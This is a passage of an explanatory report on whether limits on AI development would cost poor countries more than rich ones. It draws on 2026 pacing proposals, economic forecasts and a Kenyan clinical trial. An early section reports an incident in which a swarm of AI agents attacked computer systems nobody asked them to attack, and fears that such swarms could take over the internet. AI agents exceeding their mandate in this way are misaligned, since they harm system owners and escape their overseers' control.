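# How the forgone benefits of AI restraint fall unevenly across countries

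## Limits on AI and the benefits they may cost

Restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is any deliberate limit on how fast people develop, release or export AI systems. Its supporters want to prevent AI from helping attackers break into computer networks or build biological weapons, and from escaping its makers' control. But restraint could also delay or prevent the benefits many people hope for from AI, such as help with treating disease, raising harvests and teaching children, and this is part of the case against it. The help might matter most in poor countries, which have the fewest doctors, agronomists and trained teachers. One objection to restraint is therefore that the countries with the least say over AI would give up the most.

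A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts step by step while processing text, images and other data on many thousands of chips. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and later to run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run these open-weight models. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (AFP, via Geo News, 2026) reports that China encourages open systems while the major US companies favour closed ones, and that open models are harder to control because users can alter the parameters. This lack of control also protects users abroad, because a company or government can switch off access to a closed model but cannot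 recall weights that a hospital in Nairobi has already downloaded.

### Three kinds of restraint

Limits on training bear on models that do not exist yet. A training cap sets an agreed ceiling on the compute or the capability of new models; pacing slows the arrival of stronger models without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has worked out what pacing might look like in US law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options:

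- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running finished models for outside customers;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the companies would have to publish;
- a rule that companies may use a model to automate AI research only some months (perhaps nine) after its training ended;
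- a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors as judges.

A limit on training AI models need not limit their use, which matters when estimating what poor countries would lose from restraint. The 70% rule, for example, would require companies to use most of their chips to serve customers. This would slow the development of new models but, if anything, make existing ones more available.

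Restraint can also apply to the release of a finished model, when its maker withholds it or a government requires the maker to do so. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed giving government this power. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model were blocked because it failed the biological weapons test, nobody in Ohio or Uganda could use it for weapons or for malaria research.

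Export limits differ from both because they depend on the destination country. The US, for example, controls the sale of advanced chips to China. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants to tighten these controls by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese users from renting datacenters remotely, and cracking down on distillation (training one model on the answers of another). Companies can also decline to sell access to their models in some countries, or their governments can forbid the sale.

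The proposals tend to combine these kinds of limits. Amodei pairs slower development at home with tighter export controls, because a slowdown in democracies alone might let Chinese companies catch up. Lifland and colleagues think that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less to steal. If they are right, countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would also get improvements later, even if they had not signed any agreement.

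### What AI companies and their staff proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher count the next day, and Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of AI news, gave 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the result, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but left open when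 those tools should be used.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling outright for a slowdown and giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

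The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The steps distinguish between democratic and authoritarian governments, but not between rich and poor countries.

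Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly backed the call, Geo News reported, while President Trump dismissed the warnings as coming from "negative forces". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that a company's wish to slow down was hardly pure altruism, because it would face enormous liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and independent audits. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

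*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the outline, the government could block commercial releases, training runs, and internal uses if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still rejected a stop or a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible.

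The most concrete part of the plan is a speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended).

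No binding international cap on AI exists. The White House accord is voluntary, and the November plan is one executive's outline for American law. The July signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing. A Finnish-Norwegian call for control and the treaty drafts in circulation are not binding either. So nobody can measure the cost of an international cap by comparing countries before and after one, and every estimate compares two hypothetical futures. Export controls on chips, by contrast, are already in force and have left a record to study.

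### Benefits that come late and benefits that never come

The benefit a country forgoes under a limit on AI is what it would have gained from AI without the limit minus what it gains with it. This is a gross figure, so if the limit also averts a disaster, that gain is counted separately. Both figures are needed to tell whether the limit leaves the country better or worse off.

Suppose a screening tool would save 1,000 lives a year in some country from 2028 on. If a limit delays the tool until 2030, the forgone benefit is 2,000 lives, and from then on the country gains what it would have gained anyway. If the limit keeps the tool out permanently, the loss grows by another 1,000 lives every year and can become far larger than the loss from a delay. It is therefore a mistake to argue about what a slowdown would forgo without asking whether the benefits would be delayed or lost permanently. Pacing,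 if it works as its advocates describe, delays benefits, while a permanent ceiling, or an export limit that no government ever lifts, can block them for good.

Delay still does harm, though, because a benefit that reaches a country late can be a permanent loss for the people who needed it sooner. Nothing that happens in 2030 can help the 2,000 people who died in the example. In the September essay that called for the slowdown, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Financial losses are easier to recover from, up to a point. A farmer who gets good advice two seasons late can expect better harvests afterward, unless the two poor ones forced her to sell her land. People without savings often can't wait out a delay that others usually could.

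Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran Amodei's waiting period through the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures are rough because they come from a single model of a process that nobody has yet seen through to the end. But they show how much the details matter, since the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for would be roughly three to six times as long as the delay found for the 60-day rule.

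A delay in developing an AI model does not always delay its use in a village clinic. If the clinic will have no reliable electricity before 2032, its patients lose nothing if the model arrives in 2030 rather than 2028. The things AI needs to be useful, called its complements, include electricity, internet access, skills, local data and working institutions.

### Leading states, developing countries and India

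The leading states are those whose companies build frontier models, above all the United States and China. Developing countries are those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, based on national income per person. China is near the Bank's line between middle and high income, but this report treats it as a leading state either way, because its position on AI has little in common with that of Malawi or Bolivia. Many rich countries fit neither group because they have money, electricity and doctors but no frontier company.

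India also fits badly. It is plainly a developing country by income, and Indians share much of what poorer countries hope for from AI. Amitabh Kant, who was India's chief negotiator at the G20 and headed the government's policy think tank, argues in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* for using AI in health care, education and manufacturing instead of chasing the biggest models. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly argue that wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern because India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI.

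Yet India also builds models. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026) describes the recent debut of "Chariot-1", a series of models from the government's IndiaAI Mission. The piece is an opinion column in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so its view of a rival's prospects deserves some caution. A training cap at the level of today's frontier would not affect such models for now and would give Indian developers time to catch up, but it would bar them from going past that level while it lasted. Tighter chip export controls, if they applied to India, would hurt its developers immediately.

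India could also lose from rapid AI progress. Lan reports that its software service exports came to $221.4 billion in the 2025–26 fiscal year. The industry grew by selling large amounts of skilled labour, and AI threatens that business. The sector shed a net 1,427 jobs in one recent quarter, which is tiny for an industry with millions of workers but was the sharpest fall in well over a year. Slower AI development might therefore protect some Indian programmers' jobs even if it deprived some Indian patients of treatments.

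In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study of India and the United Arab Emirates, Joshi (2026) concludes that complete self-sufficiency, which would let a country ignore foreign limits, is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either. Most developing countries have far fewer resources for building AI than India or the United Arab Emirates.

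### The claim in three steps

The objection to restraint, spelled out, runs like this:

1. Developing countries expect large gains from AI, because experts are scarce there and AI could do part of the experts' work.
2. A cap on frontier models would therefore cost developing countries more than it would cost the leading states.
3. Their governments will therefore be less willing to join an agreement that contains a cap.

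The argument is reasonable, but each step relies on an unstated premise. A district with too few radiologists has a lot of room for improvement, but AI can help only if the district has a working X-ray machine and someone to treat the diseases found. Even if the gains from AI would be large, a cap would cause large losses only if those gains depend on models it would stop. If a model already in circulation can read the scan, the district would lose little under a cap on new models, while an export limit could take away the whole benefit.

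Whether one country loses more than another also depends on the unit of measurement. The United States earns money from selling AI as well as from using it, so it could easily lose more dollars than a poor country but a smaller share of its income, or fewer lives.

Expected losses are one of several factors in whether a government joins a cap on AI. A government that expects to lose heavily might still sign because it fears an AI disaster more, or because richer states offer it something in return. Another that expects to lose nothing might refuse because it does not trust the countries that would run the scheme.

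## Whether rich or poor countries would lose more income

Economists at the IMF, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, mostly expect AI to raise incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poor ones. If a limit on AI took those gains away everywhere, rich countries would lose more, both in dollars and as a share of income. Poor countries would be the bigger losers only if they would otherwise have caught up in digital infrastructure and the use of AI, or if a dollar counts for more when a poor person loses it.

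None of the forecasts discussed here models a training cap. Each compares an economy that benefits from AI with one that does not, but a cap would leave today's models in use, so each forecast gives at most an upper bound on the lost income. The forecasts are better for comparing countries than for estimating how much income a cap would forgo.

### Dollars, shares of income and welfare weights

The simplest measure is dollars lost. It suits a finance ministry adding up the cost of a policy, but it nearly always makes the largest economy look like the biggest loser. Dividing the loss by national income corrects for size and shows how much of its living standard a country gives up. The same percentage loss can still do far more harm to the poor, since losing 5% of income might mean a cheaper holiday for a rich family but fewer meals for a poor one.

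Economists deal with this by using a welfare weight, a factor that counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. The usual weight is income to the power of minus η (the Greek letter eta):

*weighted loss = loss in dollars × income^(−η)*

η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 0, every dollar counts the same, so the weighted loss is the loss in dollars. At η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and the weighted loss is the share of income lost. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the income.

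Economists can't observe η directly, so they infer it from how much people pay to avoid risk, how they spread spending over their lives, and how steeply governments tax high incomes. These methods give different estimates. Most values in use lie between 1 and 2. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used 1, the British Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects uses 1.3, and the economist William Nordhaus used 1.45 in later versions of his climate model. Choosing a value is partly a moral judgment about how much inequality matters.

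### The IMF's world model

*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), estimates AI's effect on GDP from three characteristics of each country or region. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. This overlap is high for accountants and low for farmhands. Preparedness is an IMF index between 0 and 1 that combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access represents the availability of chips, data and AI technology, with 1 meaning no restrictions.

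The authors took an estimate of AI's productivity gain in a benchmark country and scaled it for everyone else:

*productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access*

The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness and the low-income group scores 0.35, so weak preparedness alone reduces the group's productivity gain to less than half that of the United States. Lower exposure reduces it further. In the sector that covers farming, mining and most manufacturing, 43% of American workers have highly exposed jobs, compared with 17% in the low-income group.

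Cerutti and colleagues then fed these productivity gains into a model of the world economy in which firms invest, borrow and trade across borders. They ran it with a high and a low assumption about AI's productivity effect. With unrestricted access, GDP after ten years was higher than without AI by these percentages:

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
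| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging economies in Asia, plus Russia and others | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income group | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The differences in GDP are smaller than the formula alone would suggest, presumably because trade and investment spread some of the gains abroad.

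The paper summarizes its results as showing that the effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. This slightly overstates them, since the American gain is exactly double the low-income group's and the European gain is about 1.6 times as large. The ratio does exceed two when the United States is compared with the "rest of the world" group, and this may be the better comparison for the poorest countries. The low-income group has only eight members, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal, which the World Bank counts as lower-middle-income. Most countries below that level are in the "rest of the world" group.

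The gap is far wider in dollars. The American economy makes up 25.1% of world GDP in the model and the low-income group makes up 1.5%, so the American gain is more than 30 times as large.

When Cerutti and colleagues raised every developing region's preparedness in the model to the level of the best-prepared country among its peers, poorer regions gained more and the gap narrowed, but advanced economies stayed well ahead. Preparedness can improve while most people still work in fields, workshops and markets, where the model assumes AI has little use.

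### The WTO's scenarios, and how poorer countries could gain more

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* is more optimistic about AI generally and about poor countries in particular. It adds an "AI services" industry to a model of world trade. In the model, firms can raise productivity by buying these services to replace some human work, and AI also makes trade cheaper by helping with translation, customs rules and logistics. The report then compares GDP in 2040 with a baseline without these changes.

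In the benchmark scenario, where poorer countries do not catch up in digital technology and infrastructure, incomes rise by 13.7% in high-income economies, 10.6% in middle-income economies and 7.6% in low-income ones. Relative to income, high-income economies therefore gain nearly twice as much as low-income ones, even though this is the forecast that reporters and officials are most likely to quote in defence of poor countries' interests.

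The order can change if poorer countries catch up. In a second scenario, they close half of their gap in digital infrastructure and related policy, and the low-income gain rises to 11%, compared with about 12% in high-income economies. In a third, they also move part of the way toward the best-performing region's productivity in tasks that use AI. Low-income economies then gain 15.3% and high-income economies 12.4%. This catching up roughly doubles the low-income gain from the benchmark.

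In a fourth scenario, poorer countries get help producing AI services themselves, but this adds almost nothing to their incomes. WTO economists explain that countries can import AI, and that using it across the whole economy matters much more than having an AI industry. Under a training cap, a developing country that never builds a frontier model could therefore still get most of the forecast benefit, as long as it can buy a good enough one.

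The IMF and WTO results differ mainly because the modellers made different assumptions about how a country's distance from the technological frontier affects its gains from AI. In the IMF model, a country with poor infrastructure and few office jobs gains less because it can do less with AI. In the WTO's third scenario, the same country gains more because it starts further behind and can copy what works elsewhere. Both have happened with earlier technologies. Mobile money spread quickly in Kenya partly because so few people had bank accounts, while many other technologies reached poor countries decades late. The third scenario assumes a good deal of catching up, so its results don't show how likely that is.

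*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the staff paper behind the simulations, estimates that world GDP would rise by 13.2% over 15 years in the most favourable scenario. That is more than three times the IMF's high case of nearly 4% over ten years. The longer period explains some of the difference, but most of it comes from disagreement about how much work AI can usefully do.

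Cerutti and colleagues describe two estimates of how much AI will raise productivity. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that within ten years AI will profitably take over 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour cost of each, which would raise productivity in the United States by about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same framework but get 6.8%, because they assume that AI can affect 60% of tasks, is worth using in half of them and saves 40% of the labour cost. Both results are smaller than the product of these numbers because labour is only part of total costs. The WTO's economists used Aghion and Bunel's estimate as their average productivity gain, while the IMF's two cases lie between the two estimates.

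The forecasts differ by up to a factor of ten on the size of the gain, but much less on which countries would get the larger share.

### A test on growth in 2023

In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a BIS working paper, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) examined past growth rather than simulating the future. They reasoned that if generative AI (which produces text, code or images) was raising output, it should have helped most in industries that rely on knowledge work and in countries prepared to use it. For example, banks should have outgrown building firms by more in Denmark, which was well prepared, than in Nepal.

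The authors compared the growth of 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023, after removing effects common to a whole country or a whole industry. In countries one standard deviation higher on the IMF's preparedness index, the growth gap between highly exposed and barely exposed industries was about two percentage points wider.

The estimates for each country assume the same increase in preparedness everywhere and weight the predicted effects by the size of the country's industries. On average, growth rises by 0.6 percentage points more in advanced economies than in Cambodia, which had the smallest effect in the sample, and by 0.4 points more in emerging economies than in Cambodia. The estimates therefore show that emerging economies gain 0.2 points less than advanced ones, but not what proportion less, because that depends on how much Cambodia itself gains. If AI added nothing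 to growth in Cambodia, emerging economies would gain a third less than advanced ones. If it added a full point, the averages would be 1.6 for advanced economies and 1.4 for emerging ones, a difference of only an eighth.

The BIS also classifies Singapore and Hong Kong as emerging economies, and these two had the largest effects in that group. Without them, the average for emerging economies would be lower.

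The larger worry is that generative AI was probably too new during the study period to have changed national growth by several tenths of a percentage point. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in a McKinsey survey the following April, only a third of companies reported using generative AI regularly in at least one part of the business. Interest rates also rose sharply in those years, which could have lifted finance more in countries with large banking sectors, and these countries tend to score well on preparedness too. The study fits the view that rich countries gain more at first, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the difference.

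### Sub-Saharan Africa at present and after reforms

The smallest forecast is for the region where advocates of AI for development often hope for the most. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the IMF's African Department, uses a formula that Acemoglu and economists at the OECD developed. For each sector, the formula multiplies together the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of firms or workers using AI, and the cost savings on those tasks. It then adds up the results, weighting each sector by its share of the economy.

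Under present conditions, AI raises productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% over ten years, compared with about 1% in both Europe and the Americas. Higher productivity leads to some extra investment, which brings the total effect on sub-Saharan Africa's GDP to 0.4%.

News coverage has confused these two numbers. In Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026), Schindler described productivity and growth gains of just 0.2% as "a rounding error". IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026), which three of the paper's authors wrote, also gives 0.2% as the effect on GDP. The paper's own figure for GDP is 0.4%, which for someone with an income of $1,500 is only $6 a year by the end of the decade.

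All three factors in the formula are low. Almost four-fifths of jobs in the region have little exposure to AI, compared with about 45% in Europe. Fewer than 10% of people use AI, judging by activity on Windows computers. The authors also assume that AI saves about a third as much on farm tasks as in other sectors. Productivity gains vary widely within the region. South Africa's is about 0.4%, while several countries gain almost nothing.

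Schindler and colleagues estimate that the gain could reach 2.1% in productivity and about 4% in GDP if electricity, internet access, skills and institutions improved and AI spread faster and into more sectors. But around half of the region's people lack reliable power. About 78% of firms report regular outages, which cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average. In 2024 only 38% of Africans used the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide.

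On these numbers, sub-Saharan Africa would forgo about nine times as much GDP by failing to reform (3.6%) as by losing AI entirely under present conditions (0.4%). This weakens the objection to restraint for the region as it is now. But restraint could cost the region much more GDP as reforms succeed and governments invest in power lines, broadband and teacher training.

Schindler and colleagues warn against reading the low figure as a forecast of what AI can do, because it assumes today's obstacles. GDP also measures poorly some of the benefits people care about most. Statisticians usually value a public clinic or school by what it costs to run, so if a nurse makes better diagnoses on the same salary, measured output barely rises. Field trials in health, farming and schooling measure such benefits more directly.

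### Jobs at risk and jobs that AI could help

The World Bank (2026) gives a more hopeful comparison in its *World Development Report 2026*, estimating that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. For each job at risk, AI could therefore make about 3.6 jobs more productive in developing countries and about 1.3 in high-income countries.

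For workers who fear losing their jobs, this makes AI look better in poor countries than in rich ones. But poor countries would not necessarily lose more income without it. Automation harms the worker it replaces, but it also lets a firm produce the same output at a lower cost, which counts in the forecasts as a productivity gain. AI adds more to GDP in rich countries partly because it can replace more expensive labour there.

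The Bank's figures also describe what could happen to jobs, without the adjustment for weak infrastructure that makes the IMF's estimates so small. AI could improve a rural teacher's work, but World Bank researchers found that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. The Bank's headline claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, depends on governments closing those gaps.

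It is also uncertain which jobs AI would replace and which it would help. In sub-Saharan Africa, Schindler and colleagues find more jobs at significant risk of replacement (about 13%) than likely to benefit (just under 10%). The World Bank's figures cover all developing countries, which may explain some of the contrast. But sub-Saharan Africa has less office work than most other developing regions, so one would expect its share of jobs at risk to be lower than the World Bank's figure, and it is three times as high. The IMF and the World Bank evidently use different criteria for whether AI would help a worker or replace one. The IMF team's method also puts around 30% of European jobs at risk, about twice the World Bank's share for rich countries.

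### A worked example

Take two countries with average incomes of $80,000 and $1,500, and suppose that a limit wipes out the whole gain in the WTO's benchmark scenario. The richer country forgoes 14% of $80,000, or $11,200 a head in 2040. The poorer one forgoes 8% of $1,500, or $120. Which loss is greater depends on η:

| η | Value of a dollar to the poorer person, relative to the richer | Poorer country's weighted loss, relative to the richer country's |
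|---|---|---|
| 0 (dollars) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 (share of income) | 53 | 0.57 |
| 1.14 | 93 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 (British Treasury) | 176 | 1.9 |
| 1.45 (Nordhaus) | 319 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2,844 | 30 |

At η = 1, the richer country's loss of 14 outweighs the poorer country's loss of 8. The two losses weigh the same near η = 1.14. Above that, the poorer country's loss weighs more, and at η = 2 it weighs about 30 times as much. Most commonly used values of η are above 1.14, but Stern's, the best-known low value, is below it.

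The break-even point depends on the forecast. In the WTO's third scenario, where poorer countries catch up, they lose more even as a share of income, and the break-even point is η = 0.95. With the IMF's high case for the United States and the low-income group (5.4% and 2.7%), it is 1.17. It rises to 1.4 with the African Department's productivity gains of 1% for Europe and 0.2% for sub-Saharan Africa. In that last comparison, Europe would lose more under the Treasury's η of 1.3, but sub-Saharan Africa would lose more under Nordhaus's 1.45.

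Two refinements shrink the gap at η = 2. The first adjusts for prices, because a dollar buys more food and rent in a poor country. If $1,500 there goes as far as $4,000 would in the richer country, the poorer country's loss weighs about 11 times as much as the richer country's, instead of 30 times.

The second is that incomes vary within a country, so the weighted loss depends on who would have gained from AI. Suppose a fifth of the poorer country's people earn $4,500 each and the rest earn $750, which keeps the average at $1,500. If only the better-off fifth would have gained from AI, each of them loses $600 and the others lose nothing. At η = 2, the country's weighted loss is then a ninth of the figure calculated from average income, or about three times the richer country's. At η = 1.3, it falls below the richer country's. This case is plausible, since Schindler and colleagues expect skilled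 workers, advanced firms and cities to benefit first unless governments act. Losing a cheap tool that gave farmers good advice by text message would instead raise the weighted loss, because the people losing it would be poorer than average.

Welfare weights are also more useful for judging a policy than for predicting who will oppose it. Hardly any government treats a dollar lost by a foreigner with an income of $1,500 as equal to thousands of dollars lost by its own citizens. A finance minister in Dhaka or Washington is more likely to ask what share of national income is at stake. In most of the forecasts, the richer country would lose a larger share and so have more reason to object.

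### From the upper bound to an actual limit

The example assumes that all of AI's forecast benefits disappear, which no serious proposal for pacing would cause. If restraint delayed the WTO's forecast gains by two years, and those gains would have built up evenly over 15 years, the richer country would be short by 1.9% of income in 2040 and the poorer one by 1.1%. These losses are much smaller, at about $1,500 and $16 per person instead of $11,200 and $120, but the comparison between the countries stays the same.

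A permanent cap would not remove the whole gain either, because people would keep using existing models and get better at it. The forecasts rest largely on studies of such tools. For example, Aghion and Bunel's assumed 40% saving comes from experiments published in 2023, in which writers, programmers and customer-support staff used AI far weaker than today's. If the forecasts are right about those tools, much of the predicted gain would remain even if AI were capped at its current level.

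The upper bound, however, covers only the benefits that forecasters included, and they mostly left out what much stronger models might do, such as speeding up research. Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's both omit AI's help in producing new ideas. If a cap prevented later models from finding cures or better crops that today's models cannot, every country could lose more than its forecast gain. The forecasts do not show how that extra loss would be divided between rich and poor countries.

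The WTO's economists come closest to separating the effects of stronger AI from those of existing AI. In their benchmark scenario, advanced AI helps highly skilled workers most. In their second scenario, more basic AI of the kind already in use mainly helps workers with medium skills. High-income countries gain about 1.5 percentage points less in the second scenario, and low-income countries gain over 3 points more. The second scenario also improves poorer countries' digital infrastructure, so the effect of capping AI cannot be separated from the effect of better infrastructure.

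Cerutti and colleagues modeled a limit on access to AI, in which export restrictions and a shortage of advanced chips halved AI's productivity gains in emerging and low-income economies other than China. The ten-year rise in GDP in those economies was about one percentage point smaller on average, while advanced economies and China saw only slight changes. Emerging economies lost more than low-income ones because they were better prepared to use AI. The halving is an assumption, and countries that can run open-weight models might lose less. The choice of η hardly matters for this kind of limit. Richer countries lose almost nothing, so poorer countries lose more as a share of income and probably in dollars too.

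## What trials in health, farming and schooling have found

Field trials provide direct evidence on the first step in the objection to restraint, the claim that developing countries can expect large gains from AI because experts are scarce there.

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care, and many have no senior colleague to consult. An AI model may therefore help them more than it helps a doctor in Boston who can ask a specialist down the hall. The same reasoning applies to farmers who get no local weather forecast.

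But good advice helps only if someone can and does act on it. Roughly:

*benefit per person = improvement in the advice × chance that someone acts on it × good done by acting*

Places short of doctors have more to gain from better advice, but they also tend to be short of the drugs, laboratory tests and time needed to act on it. The advice may also fit local conditions less well, because language models are trained mostly on text from rich countries. AI could therefore help less where experts are scarce, even if its advice is excellent.

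The trials used two types of AI. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, can answer questions on almost any subject. Predictive AI does one narrow job, such as scoring an X-ray or forecasting rain, usually with a much smaller model.

### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. When a clinical officer types notes about a patient, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The officer sees a green, yellow or red signal and suggestions about diagnosis and treatment, and can ignore them.

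Michigan Public (2026) reports a case where the tool seems to have mattered a great deal. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri credits the tool and thinks she would have missed the problem on any other day.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, compared 39,849 ordinary visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Devex, an international development news site, reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients, since many people with coughs and fevers recover whatever the clinician does.

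Agweyu and colleagues therefore followed the patients. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Research assistants phoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group the patient was in. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

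Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

The group without AI did slightly better in the raw numbers, but the group with AI did better after adjustment. The likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. In Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and only 24 saw one without. If patients at such clinics generally fare worse, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Still, because the result changes direction after adjustment, it should be treated with some caution.

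The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit could still be worth having. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and running the model cost 4 cents per patient. If the estimate is right, each avoided failure cost about $8, not counting computers, software and training. Spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost to run.

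The panel's ratings of the patient records favoured AI more clearly. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and those of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have graded the AI's writing rather than the officer's care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers gave feverish patients antibiotics correctly, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition.

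This may be partly because officers often didn't follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

GPT-4o was not quite a frontier model by then. OpenAI had just released a stronger one, o3, and reports that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's test of medical conversations. A better model might help, but it would have to persuade officers who already disregarded much sound advice.

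Penda is also an unusual place to test the argument from scarcity. It audits its clinics and regularly reviews its clinicians' work, so its clinicians may have had less to gain from AI than those elsewhere. Measuring treatment failure over only 14 days could also miss long-term benefits. For example, finding an infant's heart defect could add decades of life without preventing a treatment failure within two weeks.

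### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

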